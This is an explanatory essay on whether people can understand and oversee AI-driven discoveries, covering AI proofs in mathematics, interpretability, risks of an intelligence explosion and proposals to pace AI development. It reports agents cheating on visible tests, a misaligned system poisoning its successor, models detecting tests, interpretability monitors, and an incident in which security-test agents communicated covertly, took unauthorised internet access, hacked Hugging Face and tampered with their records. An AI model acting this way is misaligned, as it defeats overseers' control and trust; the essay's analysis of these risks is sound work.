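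Machines might also use concepts that people lack. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) distinguish this from a milder possibility, that machines will have ideas people were unlikely to think of but can understand once explained. In the stronger case, researchers might find a pattern inside a model, measure when it is active and show what changes when they alter it, but still be unable to say what it stands for.

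Part of their argument is mathematical. A yes-or-no distinction sorts a system's possible states into two groups, so a system with *N* states allows 2^*N* distinctions, far more than anybody could describe. But a system can allow that many distinctions and still be easy to understand. Ten light switches have 1,024 settings, which allow 2¹⁰²⁴ distinctions, or about 10³⁰⁸. Pierucci and colleagues agree that most of these distinctions mean nothing, and that only experiments can show whether a model relies on any that people cannot express. Researchers might have missed such distinctions, they suggest, because most methods begin with a human concept, such as truthfulness, and look for it in the model. Finding familiar concepts therefore doesn't show that a model has no others.

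### Checking an answer is often easier than finding it

People might not need to follow a machine's reasoning if they can check its answers. Factoring is the standard example. To find the two prime numbers whose product is 8,051, a person could divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3, 5 and 7, and would succeed at the 23rd prime, 83. Someone who is told the answer is 83 × 97 needs only one multiplication to confirm it.

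The difference grows quickly with size. Multiplying two *n*-digit numbers by the school method takes about *n*² steps, so doubling the number of digits roughly quadruples the work. With trial division, every two digits added to the number being factored can multiply the work by ten. Other methods are much faster, but the time they need still grows steeply. *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) reports that a team split the 250-digit number RSA-250 into two 125-digit primes using the equivalent of about 2,700 years of computing on one processor core, spread over tens of thousands of machines. Checking that answer takes 125 × 125 = 15,625 multiplications of single digits, plus the additions. At five seconds each, a person with a pencil could finish in about 22 hours.

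Researchers have since factored larger numbers, including two in September 2026 (Ivezic, *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, 2026). Nobody has proved that factoring must be slow. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast method, but Aaronson rejected them (EconoTimes, *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method*, 2026). If a machine did find a fast method, people could still check its answers by multiplying, even if they didn't understand the method.

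As Aaronson explains, finding a mathematical proof may also be hopelessly slow, but a checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier ones. Most computer scientists believe that many problems have answers that are easy to check but hard to find. Whether they are right is the P versus NP question.

Checking fails when an answer comes with nothing short to check. A person can easily confirm that a program has a flaw if the machine supplies an input that crashes it, but confirming that the program has no flaw may require a proof that covers every input. If each chess position allows about 30 moves, there are about 590 trillion possible sequences for the next ten moves, so a person cannot confirm by inspection that a program has chosen the best one. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) observes that people trust such a move because the program wins.

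A check can also test the wrong thing. The agents that cheated on Vaid's programming problems passed the visible tests. A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows, but not that the formal statement means what people intended. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) warns of a formalisation that has "smuggled in the wrong question".

When an AI designs its successor, engineers can easily measure whether the new model trains faster than the old one. But no single calculation can show that the successor will never act against its users, because that claim covers situations that have not yet happened.

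### Knowing that something is true and understanding why

Even a perfect check may not explain why a result is true. The first four odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, add up to 16, or 4². A computer could confirm that the same pattern holds for the first million odd numbers, but people would still not know why. A drawing can show them. Enlarging a square of 3 × 3 dots to 4 × 4 takes three dots along one side, three along the next and one in the corner, which makes seven, the next odd number. Anyone who sees this knows that the pattern will never fail, and can apply the same reasoning to cubes.

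*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who imagines mathematicians knowing that important statements are true "but not understanding why". He thinks they would then have to rethink what mathematics is. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) similarly argues that philosophers could treat discovering and understanding as one activity when people made all the scientific discoveries, but that machines may separate the two.

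How much people need to understand a machine's discovery depends on what they want it for. An engineer who needs a stronger alloy can use one that a machine designed without understanding it, if tests show it is strong. Understanding becomes important when conditions change, because an engineer who understands the alloy can predict which changes will make it fail. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) argues that it is harder to supervise models that predict without explaining, and harder to find where they stop working. It also considers the opposite view, that some discoveries may rest on mathematics that AI systems can share only with one another, so waiting for people to understand them would slow progress.

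People already depend on technology that no individual fully understands. Boudry and colleagues think that probably no single scientist understands every detail of the discovery of the Higgs boson, a particle detected with an enormous machine. Scientists understand it collectively because each part has its experts, who can question one another. But some parts of a self-improving AI system might have no human expert.

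Relying on something without understanding it would not be entirely new either. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it works, but they had decades of experience with the same drug. If machines replaced each design with a better one every few weeks, people would never gain that much experience with any of them. This combination of poor understanding and rapid replacement would be new. Acceleration and incomprehension are otherwise separate claims, but here each problem would make the other worse.

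### What if the machines explained themselves?

A capable machine might also be an excellent teacher. It could find a simple picture, such as a drawing of dots, that explains a difficult proof, answer questions patiently and adapt its lessons to each student. If a student then understood the idea, it was not too hard for a human mind. Other aids, such as AI systems that read the literature and report what matters, would help people cope with the speed and quantity of the machines' work.

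This possibility is a good reply to the claim that people are bound to be unable to understand what smarter machines do. It does not refute Kurzweil, because a person who needs a machine's help to follow other machines is not unaided. A reply to the forum post about Deutsch illustrates the difference. The commenter expects that an enhanced future self could come to understand anything, but could not travel back and explain it all to the present self. In the same way, an adult could not explain the mathematics of semiconductors to a child in kindergarten, though the child could learn to move the symbols around without knowing what they were for.

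People who rely on an AI system to condense a million pages of analysis into ten also have to trust it not to leave out anything important. An explanation can be clear and satisfying but still wrong, and a reader who could easily spot the error would probably not have needed the explanation. Good's hope that a docile machine would teach people how to control it was circular in the same way, because they would have to trust the machine to teach them correctly.

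People can reduce how much they need to trust the machine. They can ask a second system to look for mistakes, although copies of one model may share the same blind spots. They can also test the explanation by using it to predict what the machine will do in 20 new cases they choose themselves. If 19 predictions come true, they have learned something about how the machine behaves in cases like those. They learn much less about a machine that can tell when people are testing it, or about rare situations that nobody thought to include. The test also requires people who can make the predictions. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) compares reliance on AI for details with reliance on satellite navigation, which can weaken a driver's own sense of direction.

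## Are people keeping up so far, and what is at risk if they stop?

Mathematics is the clearest test so far of whether people can keep up. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems settled a series of questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades. Many of the proofs were written in Lean, a language that spells out every step so that a program can confirm the proof is correct, even if nobody understands it. People who do understand a proof can shorten it, say which problems it will not solve, or use its ideas for something new.

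### Proofs that experts caught up with

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle made of many short conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The task is to find whether any choice of true and false for the variables meets all the conditions. With *n* variables there are 2^*n* choices, so each extra variable doubles the work of trying them all. Better methods exist, but according to the hypothesis every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some fixed *c* above zero. If *c* were 0.1, this minimum would double with every ten extra variables.

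OpenAI published its AI's refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with another. Leaving constants aside, OpenAI's algorithm takes about

2^(*n* × log log *n* / √(log *n*)) steps.

As *n* grows, the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of it, so no fixed *c* can hold. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.71 for a million variables and 0.36 for 10¹⁰⁰. The refutation matters mostly because computer scientists had relied on the hypothesis to argue that many other problems are hard.

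Experts absorbed the result quickly. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from 28 October, the theorist Lance Fortnow already cited follow-up proofs by Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, who had given up the best possible bounds to make the proofs simpler. Another researcher had drawn a new consequence from the result. Fortnow also explained that the method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported a simpler refutation.

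Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams went further with an AI proof earlier that month, in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. A clever method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and most experts believed that no method could lower the exponent. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reprints a two-year-old note whose reasons for that belief are many failed attempts and the writer's opinion. An internal Anthropic model produced a proof that the belief was wrong, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. The exponent is now 1.9992, which saves less than 2% of the steps on a list of a billion numbers. They also lowered the exponent for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network, from 3 to 2.9995. It is hard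 to strengthen a proof without knowing which of its steps could be improved, so their changes are better evidence that they understood it than a summary would be.

Number theorists did similar work on the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Its proof was among 377 results that OpenAI announced on 6 October. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), experts had worked through the proof within two weeks and found that it combined well-known ideas in a surprising way. It relied partly on techniques that two of those experts had pioneered, which must have made it easier to follow.

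### A proof of 17 million lines

The full Riemann hypothesis says, roughly, that the number of primes up to *x* never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √*x*. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. At five seconds a line and eight hours a day, a person would need about eight years to read it. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge put the length of a written version at about 60,000 pages and admitted that his earlier figure of more than 250,000 was a joke.

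Volunteers established within a day that the proof was correct. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four things they confirmed:

1. The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles without errors.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly that statement.
4. Several independent checking programs accept the proof.

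The first point guards against proving the wrong theorem, and the last against a fault in any one checker. None of the points explains the argument. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians began working on that at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into 14 components and locates the difficulty in one estimate about primes. For primes up to *x*, the estimate uses chains of about √*x* linked transformations called theta lifts, so a chain has about a million links when *x* is a trillion. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a draft guide in the style of ordinary number theory. It also follows the work of Luke Sernau, who rewrote the Lean proof with Claude and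 colleagues at Anthropic. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation.

| Version | Date | Form | Is the proof complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's original | 20 November | 17 million lines of code | Yes |
| Rubinstein's guide, second draft | 22 November | 265 pages | No, it rests on 13 unproved hypotheses |
| Sernau's compact version | 25 November | 76,000 lines of code | Yes |
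| Holtz's derivation | 2 December | Short paper | No, it leaves the main arithmetic bound underived |

Every complete version is still computer code, and the versions for human readers all have a gap at the hardest step. But Sernau's version is more than 200 times shorter than the original and appeared five days after it, so much of the original's length did not come from the difficulty of the ideas. Zador observes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof doesn't seem to have needed a new kind of mathematics, though Zador is not a mathematician and relied on automatic analysis. If that is right, people are struggling with the length and breadth of the argument, and time should help. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years, as cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

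Few of the people doing this work are unaided in Kurzweil's sense. Rubinstein wrote the guide with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. AI can also help people check human work faster. On the day Alpöge announced his proof, another mathematician posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, that also claimed to prove the hypothesis. According to Torres, readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

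### Does an unreadable proof count?

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a result like Alpöge's is not yet a proof, because a proof has to be something mathematicians can share and learn from. They admit that human proofs are often incomplete and contain small mistakes, so by their standard a flawed but instructive argument could be worth more than a perfect one nobody can read. The dispute is partly about the word "proof". Whatever people call the 17 million lines, they can now rely on the Riemann hypothesis in other work, but they cannot yet apply the method to a different problem by themselves.

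In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, the leading mathematician Terence Tao argued that mathematicians should give less credit for being first to prove something and more for "proof digestion", which includes explaining a result and finding the right proof of it. There is demand for such explanations. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about the proof.

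By then they had another major result to absorb. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The conjecture compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The change of sign makes the permanent of a large table much harder to compute. For a 100 × 100 table, a standard method finds the determinant with about a third of a million multiplications, while the best known methods for the permanent need roughly 2¹⁰⁰ operations, or 10³⁰. The AI proofs establish that the work for the permanent must grow faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

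Both proofs have versions in Lean. In *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a report in China's Science and Technology Daily, 张 (2026) states that no mathematician had yet checked all of Anthropic's proof by hand. That was three days after its release, too soon to say whether people will find it hard. A bigger worry than the delay is that the proof arrived three days after Alpöge's, and few specialists can digest such work.

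There may soon be fewer mathematicians to digest new proofs. For *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff gathered answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said that their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so the survey is evidence about morale, not about how well anyone understands the proofs that followed. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to reply. But if many young mathematicians do leave, proofs will take longer to digest, even if humans are capable of understanding every one.

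### Grandmasters and a machine's ideas

A chess program only plays its moves, whereas a proof at least sets out its steps. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to find the ideas behind a program's moves and teach them to people. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that learned chess in the same way. They looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected, and treated these patterns as concepts. They then discarded concepts already common in human games, and any that a weaker version of AlphaZero could not learn from examples.

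Four leading grandmasters tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. All four did better the second time, but with so few players and no comparison group, some of the gain could have come from practice or from easier puzzles. Schut and colleagues also kept only concepts that a weaker learner could pick up. The experiment therefore suggests that people can learn some of what a machine has discovered for itself, but it could not have revealed an idea that people are unable to learn. AlphaZero also did not change while the grandmasters studied, whereas a system in the middle of an intelligence explosion would keep improving.

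### Models and code that nobody fully follows

People have had less success in understanding the models themselves. *Interpretability* is the study of what happens inside a model, and Anthropic has one of the best-known teams working on it. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, and on 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team was shifting away from that goal and towards safety work that could bring benefits within 18 months.

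The team has made more progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them. If a model were planning to cheat on a test, such a monitor might detect the plan before the model acted. The team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. A translation can leave something out, and nobody has the equivalent of Lean to check it. Partial understanding may be enough to catch many problems, but engineers would need a fuller account to rule one out.

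Ordinary code should be easier to follow, since people can read it. Yet Anthropic, where human code review is already a bottleneck, reports that some staff lose track of their own projects, largely because there is so much more code. An engineer who merges eight times as much code as before would need eight times as long to read it as carefully, and may instead hand much of the reading to another AI system. These reports don't establish how much of the company's code no person understands. But the staff chose these projects and can stop them at any time, so the reports are an early sign that people can be in charge of work and still lose track of it.

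### What could go wrong

Chan and colleagues name three dangers of an intelligence explosion: society may adapt too slowly, people may lose oversight of AI, and checks on power may weaken. Society could adapt too slowly even if people understood every advance, while the loss of oversight depends much more on a failure to understand. Checks on power could weaken if only a few people understood and controlled the systems.

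New York adopted its RAISE Act, a safety law for developers of advanced AI, in December 2025, but it does not take effect until January 2027. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a delay of about a year would span as much progress as a decade does now. Faster progress might be tolerable if defences accelerated equally. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in computer security, where attack and defence are both mostly software. Defence is harder in biology because, although AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. The order of discoveries also matters, because developers might build a model that can help design a pathogen before they have good safeguards against misuse.

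People could lose oversight gradually. As AI systems take over research, staff have fewer chances to notice faults and less of the expertise needed to recognise them. They can use other AI systems to look for faults, but nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. A system with aims its developers never intended could then "poison" its successor, for instance by adding training examples that teach it the same aims. If engineers rely on that successor to inspect later models, the fault could persist for many generations.

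A milder failure has already happened. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on security tests communicated through a makeshift message board. They obtained internet access without permission, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to tamper with records of what they had done. METR found that about 700 of them took part in the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test was scored. People lost oversight while the attack was under way, though investigators later reconstructed the events. A more capable system might leave fewer traces or spread to computers its developers do not control. Chan and colleagues warn that, at the extreme, loss of control could lead to human extinction.

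Checks on power work only while no one can outmanoeuvre everyone else. A state with a modest lead in AI might use an intelligence explosion to gain a decisive military advantage, and rivals who feared this might attack first. There is also a danger within countries. A leader who wants to seize power illegally today needs thousands of officials and soldiers to cooperate, and many may refuse. The leader would have fewer people to persuade if machines could do more of their work.

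Wide access to AI would help preserve those checks, but delays in access matter more as progress accelerates. Edwards and Emberson, whom Chan and colleagues cite, estimate that openly available models lag about four months behind the best private ones. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. A company or government that kept its newest model secret for a few months could then be much further ahead than any is now.

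Chan and colleagues stress that all of this is uncertain. Society would have more time if the acceleration were limited to fields such as mathematics and hacking, or if slow experiments, supply chains and regulation held it back. AI might speed up safety research as well as the risks.

### Do institutions set the pace?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put much more weight on such delays. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they accept that AI is transformative and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. But they expect the timing of its effects to depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability. A hospital that gets a much better diagnostic model still has to redesign its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's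 performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The record in mathematics fits this view well.

This is a strong argument about the economy as a whole. It is weaker when applied to misuse, because a criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to wait for the hospital to reorganise. Slow institutions would then delay the benefits and the defences more than the attacks. The argument also hardly applies to an AI company that automates its own research, since a single organisation has strong reasons to adapt quickly and can do so on its own. Kapoor and colleagues still call for institutional reform, and they describe society's resilience, its ability to withstand and recover from harm, as the most neglected defence against the risks of AI. Many of the preparations that Chan and colleagues recommend, such as emergency plans and better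 medical countermeasures, would strengthen that resilience whether or not an explosion ever happened.

### Making the machines wait

Others want to slow the cycle itself. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more specific proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a general pause, but his plan would require developers to assess risks, admit outside evaluators and accept that the government can block dangerous training. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

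The wait directly lengthens generation time. If training takes three months and a company must wait another three before using the new model for research, it can complete two rounds a year instead of four. Rounds could never shrink to weeks or days, but the gain from each could still grow. The effect of the wait would also depend heavily on how "much stronger" is defined. A company might avoid the wait by building ten models in a row, each only 10% better than the last, and the final model would be about 2.6 times as good as the one it started with.

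Anthropic has begun to impose weaker limits on itself. It delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and as an experiment it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime, so much of the progress that would have gone into the model can still go into it later. The estimate does not cover a legal wait that applied to all companies.

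David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The concern is reasonable, because a large company can pay for evaluators and withstand months of delay more easily than a small rival can. But a rule can favour Anthropic and still reduce the danger. Chan and colleagues also worry that governments could use badly designed powers to slow every company except a favourite. They propose mandatory reporting on automated research, independent auditors inside companies, and ways for countries to verify that others are keeping to an agreement. Without verification, a country that waited would have to trust its rivals to wait too.

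A wait also has to be long enough for people to learn something. Experts needed only days to simplify the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so 90 days would have been enough. They may need years to distil the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and interpretability researchers still cannot fully explain any leading model. During a 90-day wait, evaluators could run many tests on a new model and look for signs of deception, but they would probably have to decide whether to let it help build its successor before anyone understood how it works.
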